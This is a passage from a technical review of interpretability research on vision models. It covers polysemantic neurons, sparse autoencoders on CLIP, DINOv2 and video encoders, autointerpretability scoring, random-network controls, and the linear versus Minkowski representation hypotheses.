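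Curve detectors are probably the most closely studied neurons in InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* examined ten of them in a single layer. Each prefers curves of one orientation, responds less as the curve rotates away from it, and largely ignores brightness, texture and colour. Together they cover all orientations, but unevenly. Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the layer, and found additional curve detectors that had no neuron of their own and filled gaps between the known ones. At least some of the neurons that had looked uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features.

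This is good evidence that studying individual neurons misses some features in InceptionV1's early layers. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because the missing detectors could be spread over several neurons even if there are no more features than neurons.

Polysemantic neurons also occur in ResNets, a later family of convolutional classifiers. *PURE* (2024) splits these neurons into separate features according to which lower-level neurons drive them. If one set of lower-level neurons drives a neuron on one kind of image and another set drives it on a different kind, the method treats the two as separate features. Judged with CLIP, it separated features better than methods that group images by their pattern of neuron activations. This suggests that some polysemantic neurons can be split into their features without a learned dictionary, because the features depend on different lower-level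 neurons.

Vision transformers are hard to compare with these networks. In InceptionV1, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. A transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating all its coordinates and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights would leave the outputs unchanged. The individual coordinates of a vision transformer's residual stream would therefore be uninterpretable even if the stream held few features. The neurons inside the feed-forward layers are the only fair counterpart to InceptionV1's neurons, but SAE studies of vision transformers have mostly used the residual stream.

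### The argument that neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew much of its interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper argues that networks don't combine unrelated things when they run short of neurons, and that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence from InceptionV1.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the kind of architectural improvements that later designs use to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused neurons to mix features, the retrained network should have had the same problem, because it was the same size.

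As a more direct test of the theory, Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range in size. Under superposition, a small network should combine unrelated features to save space. The small networks instead had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

Third, the car detector seemed to spread into dog neurons. The car feature is stored there in superposition only if a later neuron recovers it from that particular combination of neurons. Cammarata reports that none does, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

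This is the most direct evidence so far that a shortage of neurons did not cause the polysemanticity in vision's most famous polysemantic network. However, it comes from an essay that Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, it concerns a modified network, and raters may disagree about what counts as "easy to interpret". When Cammarata retrained the original design, the deep layers were still messy, though the least legible neurons seemed to have expanded into neighbouring subjects rather than arbitrary ones. Gorton's missing curve detectors are in early layers, so the argument may well not apply to them.

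The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood, counting positive and negative activations separately. The numbers depend on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as one function. In one example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A rater who saw only the final examples could easily call the neuron polysemantic.

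*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work examined what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for an unrelated question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John". A feed-forward neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector, so if that vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

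*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, takes a more moderate position on whether neurons have single meanings. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss, the error measure that training minimises, by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, but some were genuinely polysemantic. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

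inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open language models. The share of neurons that a model needs on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent falls with size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in the Gemma 3 family. The number needed rises, however, and is about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Someone tracing a single prediction in a large model therefore has more neurons to read, even if each of them is clear.

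These results remove some of the reason for preferring SAEs, though they don't show that SAEs are useless. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steered language models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

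Only the retrained InceptionV1 networks in this work use images. The studies by Shone and Dunlap, Tigges and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and inneratom-ai all use language models. An equivalent test on a vision transformer would examine what each feed-forward neuron in CLIP or DINOv2 adds to a patch token. The Jacobian lens, which several of the studies described earlier applied to images, could be used to interpret these additions wherever there is a head with named outputs.

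### What a sparse autoencoder learns

For an activation x, an SAE computes a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and uses it to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching number in z gives its strength. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b and b_enc to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

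The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises every active entry, so a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z. Many SAEs also add a term to revive dead entries, which are never active.

In the worked case, an SAE with three entries could recover the directions for ear, wheel and brick from example activations alone. But the objective favors short descriptions, which are not always the ones a model uses. The activation for an ear and a wheel together, (0.5, 0.87), also has length 1. Describing it as ear plus wheel adds 2 to the penalty, while describing it with a single entry that points in the same direction adds 1. If ears and wheels often appear together in the training images, the penalty favors using a spare entry to learn "ear and wheel" as one feature. The SAE's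 dictionary can therefore reflect which things appear together in the training images as well as the features the network uses.

Researchers usually judge an SAE by three numbers that they can compute without anyone looking at the features. L0 is the average number of active entries per token. Explained variance, or R², is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The third number is how much worse the model's output becomes when x̂ replaces x as the model runs.

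### Image models need more entries per token

Researchers have trained SAEs on robot policies and many vision encoders. One SAE for DINOv2 has a dictionary of 32,000 concepts. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the larger open collections, with more than 80 sets of SAE weights for CLIP and for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Its SAEs map the 768 numbers that represent a token to 49,152 possible features.

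The image SAEs were much less sparse than those for text. SAEs for GPT-2 Small, whose tokens also have 768 numbers, use 12 to 74 entries per token. For CLIP, SAEs that explained a comparable share of the variance needed more than 500 entries per patch. When Joseph and colleagues limited an SAE to 64 or 128 entries, many of its features were still polysemantic. Another researcher had trained an SAE for the image encoder of the generator Kandinsky. It used 122,631 entries for a single CLS token, yet it worked well for steering the pictures.

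Five hundred entries are only about 1 per cent of the dictionary, but they replace 768 numbers, so the description is nearly as long as the original. This fits poorly with the toy account, in which superposition works because few features are active at once. Perhaps a patch contains far more than a word does. Joseph and colleagues suggest that visual input may be denser than language and may lack its long tail of rare items.

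They also point out that CLIP-B/32 processes only about 50 tokens per image, while GPT-2 can take 1,024 at a time. At 500 active entries per patch, an image uses about 25,000 in total, which is similar to the roughly 12,000 to 76,000 for a full GPT-2 context. But this comparison treats one picture as the equivalent of several pages of text, and it doesn't make any single patch easier to interpret.

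Part of the gap may come from treating all tokens alike. In the deeper layers, the SAEs used more of their dictionary for the CLS token and less for patches, which is consistent with information about the whole image moving into the CLS token. A single limit on active entries is therefore probably wrong for one of the two kinds of token. The remaining explanation is that training methods tuned on text work poorly on images, and that better methods would find a sparser description. Joseph and colleagues left the question open. If no sparser description exists, the toy models of superposition are a poor guide to image encoders.

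Joseph and colleagues also found that, surprisingly, some reconstructions improved the model. For CLIP's CLS token, putting the output of an SAE with 64 active entries back into the network lowered the loss at several layers, even though an SAE always loses some information. The effect grew towards the end of the network and also appeared at some layers of DINO. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, but they did not establish the cause. The SAEs were trained only on ImageNet photographs, so they may also have discarded variation that is useless for such photographs but useful elsewhere. In either case, low damage to the output doesn't prove that the SAE reproduces the activations faithfully, and someone who studies the dictionary is studying a slightly different model from the one in use.

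### Whether people can read the entries

An SAE can reconstruct its input well and still have features that mean nothing to a person. Researchers who work on text test for this with an autointerpretability score. A language model writes an explanation of a feature from examples. Researchers then give the explanation to a language model, which predicts where the feature will be active in new text. If the predictions are accurate, the explanation describes at least part of what activates the feature.

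Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the score to images. They cut each image into a four-by-four grid and had a vision-language model caption every square. For each entry, they took the ten images that activated it most. They gave a Gemma language model the captions and activation strengths for five of them and had it name the common concept. The model then predicted the activation in every square of the other five images and of five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, as expected.

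They trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three image encoders (DINOv2, a ViT classifier and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP) and three sets of photographs. One of the SAE types, matching pursuit, selects dictionary entries one at a time, using each to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed.

| SAE type | Share of entries active | Explained variance | Overlap between dictionary directions | Autointerpretability score |
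|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty | about 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

Every SAE reconstructed the activations well, but the autointerpretability score varied almost twentyfold. This score did not correlate strongly with any of the standard metrics. It also did not correlate with the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate an entry are, although both scores are meant to capture readability. In the theory behind SAEs, sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions should go together, but here the sparser codes came with directions that overlapped more.

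Some of these results reflect the choice of SAEs more than they reflect vision. The 27 SAEs fall into three clusters by type, so differences between the types probably drive many of the correlations. An SAE with half of its entries active is hardly sparse, and even the TopK versions were far denser than Prisma's. A low score may also be due to the captioner, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, because the language model is not given the picture.

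Their survey of human readers only weakly supports the new score. Participants explained two entries, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their activations on new images. Across the 14 usable images, the language model's scores and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to very close. The gap between reconstruction and readability doesn't depend on the survey, though, and is enough reason not to treat a high R² as evidence that the features make sense.

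The images that activate an entry most can also suggest the wrong concept. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) compared explanations based on such images with a causal alternative. They gave a vision-language model a blank white picture, added one SAE direction to every patch token inside its vision encoder and asked the model what it saw. For one entry, the top images led to the explanation "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but with the steered blank picture, the model described thin, intertwining branches with berries. Because birds sit on branches, the top images couldn't show which of the two the entry responded to.

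Among the 300 entries where the two methods differed most on one measure, explanations from top images mistakenly described a background as an animal in 125 cases when a heatmap marked the active region. The number fell to 23 when the researchers blacked out everything except that region.

Overall, steering alone did worse than heatmaps. Ferrando and colleagues generated new pictures from each explanation and checked whether they activated the entry more than random photographs did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, steering scored 0.68 for the encoder of Gemma 3, explanations from heatmaps scored 0.79, and a combination of the two scored 0.84. Random vectors of the same length did much worse than SAE directions, so the directions have specific effects on the combined model's answers. This is evidence towards the grade of use, but steering applies the same push to every patch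 of a blank image, which is very different from the encoder's normal inputs.

### Features that flicker in video

In a video encoder, a feature for "hand" should also stay active while the hand remains in view. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs on VideoMAE and on DINOv2 applied to the frames of a clip. Most of their tests used 10,000 clips of people handling objects, with captions such as "Pushing [something] from left to right".

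Many of the features were interpretable. One responded to flat surfaces in clips of quite different actions, and another to objects being pushed off a table. But the features were unstable from frame to frame. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6. Dokme and Vishwanath measured the correlation between a feature's strength in one frame and in the next. The average was 0.277 for the SAE's features, compared with 0.435 for DINOv2's own activations.

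They blame the TopK rule for the flicker. Their SAE keeps the 64 strongest entries for each patch and sets the rest to zero. An entry that ranks 64th in one frame and 65th in the next therefore drops from a substantial value to zero, although the picture has hardly changed. This makes the flicker mostly a product of the SAE, which treats every patch in every frame as a separate example.

Their remedy adds a term to the training objective. For the SAE code z_t of a patch in frame t and the code z_t+1 at the same position in the next frame, the added term is

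−log [ exp(sim(z_t, z_t+1) / τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z_t, z_j) / τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the codes of the patches in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the term separates matching patches from others. The term is small when a patch's code is more similar to its successor's code than to the codes of other patches. In a further variant, the first fifth of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation by itself.

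| Version, on DINOv2 | Explained variance | Correlation between frames | Accuracy of an action probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Standard SAE, smoothed afterwards | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| SAE with the added term | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Same, with the dictionary split, tuned for steadiness | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

Smoothing the features after training barely made them steadier and sharply reduced the accuracy of the probe used to identify the action. The added training term improved both steadiness and probe accuracy but worsened reconstruction. Even the standard SAE left more than half of the variation unexplained, and the steadiest version left nearly three quarters. That version was also steadier than DINOv2, so its steadiness comes from the training objective and isn't evidence of how DINOv2 represents time. The method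 also relies on objects staying roughly in place between frames. On a second dataset with more camera movement, the probe did worse with features from either kind of SAE than with DINOv2's raw activations.

For the SAE with the added term, removing the ten features the probe weighted most cut its accuracy from 20.2 to 10.9 per cent, while removing ten random features made no difference. This shows which features the probe relies on. Neither DINOv2 nor VideoMAE has an action classifier that could use these features in the same way, so the result shows only what a probe can decode from them.

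Dokme and Vishwanath also showed that the monosemanticity score can mislead when comparing SAEs on different encoders. The score measures how similar clips are in the encoder's own activations, and some encoders place all clips close together. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36, but both scored about 0.68 when similarity was measured with CLIP instead. The original gap is therefore not good evidence that training on video gives much cleaner features. The score can still compare two SAEs on the same encoder.

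### Would an untrained network look just as good?

In one control, Dokme and Vishwanath froze the SAE's dictionary at random directions and trained only the encoder. Explained variance, measured this time on averages over whole clips, fell from 0.910 to 0.578, but the action probe's score barely changed (19.6 per cent against 19.7). An SAE can therefore support good performance on a task even when its dictionary directions are meaningless.

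To see what SAEs find in a network that has learned nothing, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. One kind of copy kept the mean and variance of each original weight matrix so that activations had a realistic scale. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain 100 entries from each SAE, then tested how well each explanation picked out the words that activated its entry.

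In the larger models, the trained and random networks had close scores. Their reconstruction metrics were often similar too. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a negative control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the explanations did little better than chance. So the test can detect an absence of structure, but it often can't distinguish structure the network learned from structure already in the text.

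Two explanations seem plausible. The input may already consist of many rare features, which a random network largely preserves, or the random network may itself make its input sparser. Heap and colleagues found support for the first explanation when they mixed three rare features into two dimensions, passed them through a small random network and recovered three sparse signals from its output.

In random networks, an entry mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth, while in trained networks, deeper entries responded to a growing range of words, which suggests more abstract features. The usual scores don't reflect this difference because an entry for a single word is very easy to explain.

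The same experiment could be run on images by training an SAE on an untrained vision encoder, but the controls in the vision studies test other parts of the process. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled captions, Ferrando and colleagues steered with random vectors, and Dokme and Vishwanath froze a random dictionary, all using trained vision encoders. The outcome with an untrained encoder is hard to predict from other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess games in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare. Photographs may be closer to text, since Olshausen and Field's work suggests that edges and textures already form a sparse code. If so, an SAE on an untrained vision encoder could find clear features for stripes,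 colours and curves. Interpretable features from a trained encoder would then be evidence of learning mainly where they go beyond those, for example by responding to the same object in different colours and poses.

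## Are visual concepts straight directions?

An SAE can only describe an activation as a sum of fixed directions. If a model represented colours as a ring, or "rabbit" as a region, an SAE would still return straight directions, and many of them might look sensible. So finding sensible directions with an SAE doesn't show that an image model represents concepts as directions.

### The full hypothesis and two weaker claims

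Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state the linear representation hypothesis in the form that SAEs assume. For an activation a with d numbers, there is a dictionary of c directions v₁, …, v_c, each of length 1, such that

a = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_c v_c

under three conditions:

1. The dictionary is overcomplete: c is much larger than d.
2. Its directions are nearly perpendicular: |v_i · v_j| ≤ ε for every pair, where ε is small.
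3. The code is sparse: at most k of the strengths z are non-zero, where k is much smaller than c.

This definition includes superposition, but concepts could be directions without it. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) treats superposition as a related but distinct idea. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that the three conditions are at most necessary, since a dictionary could satisfy all of them with entries that nobody can interpret.

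Researchers often cite the linear representation hypothesis when they have evidence only that a linear probe can read a concept or that adding one vector can control it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces both claims to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues. Park's group added a third claim, that all pairs of inputs differing only in the concept differ along a shared direction. They showed that the three claims fit together if angles are measured suitably, but their proof covers only the last layer of a language model, so each claim needs its own test anywhere else.

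A direction that reads a concept sometimes also controls it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that adding a probe's weights to the activations could change the targeted concept in a model's description of a scene and leave the rest accurate. But when Lee and colleagues connected vision encoders to Qwen language models, some directions that read a concept had no effect on the output at any strength.

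A failed probe is hard to interpret too, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong concept. The survey's example is a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when they classified pieces as black or white, but 99 per cent when they classified them as "my piece" or "your piece".

### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained an SAE on the base-size DINOv2, which represents each image as 261 tokens of 768 numbers each: 256 patches, a CLS token and four registers, which are extra tokens with no patch. The SAE's dictionary has 32,000 entries, and with only eight active per token it explained more than 88 per cent of the variance. This is far sparser than the CLIP dictionaries in Prisma, which needed more than 500 entries per patch, so image models do not always need dense codes. However, the difference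 in encoders or in training methods could explain the gap.

SAEs often learn different dictionary entries on each training run. To reduce this variation, Fel and colleagues required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations. They approximated those activations with 128,000 cluster centres from 1.4 million ImageNet images.

They then examined which entries matter for three tasks. DINOv2 doesn't output labels or distances, so each task needs a linear readout trained on top. If w is the readout's weight vector for one output, then

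importance of entry i = (average strength z_i) × (v_i · w)

Classification used the widest range of entries. For segmentation, which assigns every part of a picture to an object or surface, each of the 50 most important entries was active along the edges of objects. To study the entries for depth, the researchers blurred, warped and filtered the images and recorded which entries changed. This separated the entries into three main families, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and soft lighting, and to changes between fine and coarse texture. Many entries responded to more than one of these cues.

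In classification, for several classes including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important entries was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They vanish when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors. The researchers also masked random parts of each image, with 8,000 runs per explanation, and found that the animal's region affected the entry most, even though the entry was active elsewhere.

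Fel and colleagues interpret this as a learned negation, in which the entry represents that a rabbit is in the image but not in this patch. A simpler explanation for part of it is that attention spreads the object's identity to the background, as it seems to in the classifiers Vilas and colleagues studied. That doesn't explain why the entry is inactive on the animal itself. Whatever the reason, a heatmap of such an entry would make the classification appear to rely on the grass when it depends on the rabbit.

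These results show what a linear readout can extract from DINOv2. They are weaker evidence of how DINOv2 uses that information, because the readouts were not part of its training.

### What the dictionary's geometry suggests

Some of the geometry fits the hypothesis. Each entry is spread over many of the 768 coordinates, so concepts don't line up with single coordinates. This is weak support, since little about a transformer's residual stream would make them line up anyway.

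Some entries also come in nearly opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. Fel and colleagues describe these pairs as compatible with sparse coding in one place and as a departure from near-perpendicular directions in another. Both descriptions are fair. Opposite directions have a dot product of −1, which breaks the second condition. But this SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs two entries to represent an axis with two meaningful ends, and an axis from black to white is still a straight line. Some of the toy networks by Elhage and colleagues also arranged their features in opposite pairs.

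Other results fit less well. Fel and colleagues spread 32,000 directions as far apart as they could, so that no two overlapped by more than 0.066. The SAE's entries started out random, and training moved them away from this arrangement and into clusters. The 100 most important entries for any one task were more alike than 100 random ones. Three entries were active across the whole dataset rather than sparsely, and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

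The clusters may arise because activations vary more along some directions than others, and an SAE that minimises squared error will put more entries along those directions, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. Their requirement that entries be averages of real activations may add to the effect. In a comparison by Chiaburu and colleagues, the overlap between entries also depended heavily on the type of SAE. The geometry of a dictionary therefore depends partly on the method that produced it.

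Fel and colleagues also looked at patch tokens without an SAE. Within one image, the tokens form a smooth, low-dimensional set, in which a few directions explain most of the variation. Position explains only part of this structure. A linear decoder could recover a patch's exact location up to layer 8, but by the final layers only a rough two-dimensional map remained. When they removed that map, the tokens still varied smoothly across the image.

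### A sum of mixtures

To account for this smoothness, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. A model has several groups of archetypes, or typical examples, perhaps one group for animals and one for colours. Each active group contributes a convex mixture of its archetypes, which is a weighted average whose weights are not negative and add up to one. The token is the sum of these mixtures:

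x = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij a_ij, with w_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_ij = 1 for each active group i

Here a_ij is archetype j in group i, and only a few groups are active at once. The name comes from the Minkowski sum, the set of all points formed by adding one point from each of several regions.

An invented token with two numbers shows how this works.

| Group | Archetypes | Weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
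| Animal | rabbit (4, 0), fox (0, 2) | 0.75, 0.25 | (3, 0.5) |
| Colour | brown (1, 3), white (1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 1.5) |
| Token | | | (4, 2) |

The vector from fox to rabbit is (4, −2). Adding a quarter of it to the token gives (5, 1.5), a pure rabbit of the same colour. Adding all of it gives (8, 0), which no mixture of these archetypes can produce because the first number never exceeds 5. The point (8, 0) would mean "rabbit" more strongly under the linear hypothesis, but under the Minkowski hypothesis it has no meaning, and the model's later layers have never processed anything like it.

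A linear probe would still recover the weight of "rabbit" exactly here, by subtracting 1 from the first number and dividing by 4. Steering by a small amount would also work, so we couldn't use either result to tell the two hypotheses apart.

Attention produces such sums. A head's attention weights are never negative and add up to one, so its output is a convex mixture of value vectors, and the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. DINOv2's training may also encourage such sums, since it matches images and hidden patches against two lists of 128,000 learned prototypes.

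However, Fel and colleagues' proof covers attention outputs, and the step from there to concepts is less rigorous. An attention head mixes value vectors that change with each image, whereas the hypothesis needs archetypes that stay the same across images. Feed-forward layers also add to the residual stream, and their outputs are not mixtures. Language models use the same kind of attention, so if the argument is right, it should apply to them too.

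If the hypothesis is right, the effect of steering should grow until the activation reaches an archetype, then level off or reverse. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could be why steering with SAE directions often stops helping at high strengths, and that it would be better to move an activation towards a known point and stop there. But under almost any account, steering should work less well once an activation leaves its normal range, so a plateau alone is poor evidence for archetypes.

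Another consequence is that nobody could recover the groups from one layer's activations alone, because different groups can give the same sums. In the example, subtracting 1 from the first number of both colours and adding 1 to the first number of both animals would change all four archetypes but leave every possible token the same. Fel and colleagues think that attention weights and earlier layers may contain the missing information.

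### How well is the alternative supported?

Fel and colleagues call their evidence "preliminary", which seems right. In one test, straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. But a path that steps from one real token to the next will almost inevitably stay close to that region. The straight-line result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The result fits only if different tokens use different groups, which the hypothesis allows but this test did not check.

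In another test, the researchers rebuilt each image's tokens as mixtures of a few archetypes fitted to that image. Ten archetypes gave a smaller error than the SAE, even though the mixtures followed much stricter rules. But the SAE had to use one fixed dictionary for every image. The fit also used only one group of archetypes, so it didn't test sums of mixtures. The archetypes formed clusters whose members tended to be active together, as groups would, but these clusters appeared after an algorithm had sorted the archetypes to find them. The researchers did not steer the model in any of these tests.

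There seems to be no direct test on a language model. The closest work is by Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, who divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into thousands of regions. They describe an activation by the centre μ of its region plus a position along ten local directions. To steer, they move it part of the way to a centre:

x_new = (1 − α)x + αμ, with α between 0 and 1

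This steering method can't overshoot the centre, which is similar to what archetypal steering would require. It worked better in most settings than adding an SAE direction or a difference between averages, and it roughly doubled the median score in Gemma, but it did worse than simple prompting.

Directions within regions still mattered. Without them, Shafran and colleagues' accuracy in isolating the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question fell from 80 to 39 per cent, although they could isolate a place's continent in Gemma about as well using only the regions' centres. Their method usually assigns an activation to one region, so it doesn't test whether activations are sums of several mixtures. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends the method to vision-language models.

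In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) found that class averages play a similar role in vision, audio and language models. They classified 85.5 per cent of ImageNet images correctly by comparing each image's DINOv3 vector with the average vector for every class. When they randomly rotated each class's deviations from its average, keeping the deviations the same size, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Errors therefore come from variation towards a few rival classes, not from the amount of variation. In the language model Qwen3-32B, examples of "cookie" varied towards "food" and "delicious".

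This is good evidence that image and language models share some geometry. It doesn't favour archetypes over directions, because Avidan and colleagues scored each class by multiplying the activation by a single direction.

### Depth takes dozens of directions

A concept that is easy to read linearly can still occupy many dimensions. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares how the encoders DINOv2, MAE and iBOT represent depth (the distance to each part of a scene) in indoor scenes. MAE, a masked autoencoder, is the image counterpart of VideoMAE, and iBOT combines ideas from DINOv2 and MAE. The score is the share of depth predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true value.

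| Encoder | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe on single patches | Decoder that combines patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

Using a linear probe lowers depth accuracy slightly for DINOv2 and more for MAE. For MAE, combining patches helps more than using a nonlinear probe on single patches, so some of its depth information is spread over several patches. How linearly an encoder represents depth therefore depends on what it learned to predict.

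Zhou and colleagues then broke the linear probe's weights down into perpendicular directions, ranked by importance. They kept only the part of the activations along the top k directions and passed it to the same probe without retraining. MAE reached 98 per cent of its linear score with 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed 64 or more. They suggest that DINOv2 needs more because a linear probe can read more fine detail from its activations. With random directions, the score stayed below 0.18.

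No single direction represents depth in these models. The exact number of directions may depend on the probe, since this one chooses among 256 depth ranges and a different kind might need fewer. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the probe from other starting points, only about the first 16 directions were similar. How readable each property was also depended on the layer. In DINOv2, which has 24 layers, surface orientation was most readable at layer 18, depth at layer 21 and object type at layer 24.

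The experiment changed the probe's input but not how the encoder ran, so it shows what can be decoded, even though the paper's title includes the word "intervention".

### Is "three" the same direction everywhere?

A direction for "three" would be of limited use if it worked only on handwritten digits. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 vision encoders on ten concepts. For number, they used images of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered objects such as spheres.

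Within each kind, they paired every image of "two" with a similar image of "three" and subtracted one final vector from the other, which gives a difference Δ_k for each pair. The score is

consistency = average over k of cos(Δ_k, average of the other differences)

It is 1 if all the differences point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers tested whether a direction transfers by comparing the differences in one kind of image with the average difference in another.

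Over all ten concepts, the directions were more consistent than chance in 99.1 per cent of tests within one kind of image, but in only 52.2 per cent of tests across kinds. For the step from two to three, they were more consistent than chance in 100 per cent of tests within one kind and 46.9 per cent across kinds. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity.

| Encoder | Consistency within one kind | Transfers above chance, of 12 | Consistency in those transfers |
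|---|---|---|---|
| ViT classifier | 0.45–0.59 | 4 | 0.03–0.05 |
| MAE | 0.52–0.67 | 2 | 0.30–0.34 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47–0.61 | 6 | 0.08–0.12 |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 12 | 0.08–0.29 |
| SigLIP | 0.65–0.86 | 12 | 0.17–0.54 |

In DINOv3, dots, fingers and spheres share a weak direction, but handwritten digits share none with any of them. That makes sense for a model trained without text, because a written "3" doesn't look like three objects. In CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captions, digits share a direction with the other images. The captions may well have supplied the link, though these models also differ from DINOv3 in their training data, and Sonthalia and colleagues don't claim a cause. Even in SigLIP, most transfers are far from a single common direction.

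Visual similarity seems to matter more generally. The direction from dog to horse transferred between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3 per cent of tests, and the direction from young to old transferred between faces and hands in 94.6 per cent. For the direction from dry to wet, only 18.3 per cent of transfers beat chance. Directions that transferred also worked better as probes on kinds of image not used to find them. The study covers only final vectors and includes no steering, so it is still unclear whether the encoders use these directions.

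### Curved features in language models

Language models also represent some concepts in ways other than straight directions, and the survey by Lee and colleagues lists many examples. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, as some video models do for the direction of motion. Several language models represent numbers as a spiral when they add them. One study in the survey found a code based on closeness to typical points in both DINOv2 and GPT-2 Large. Linearity also varies between facts of a similar form. In two language models, researchers found a linear representation for the link between a country and its capital, but none for the link between a company and its chief executive, which appears less often in text.

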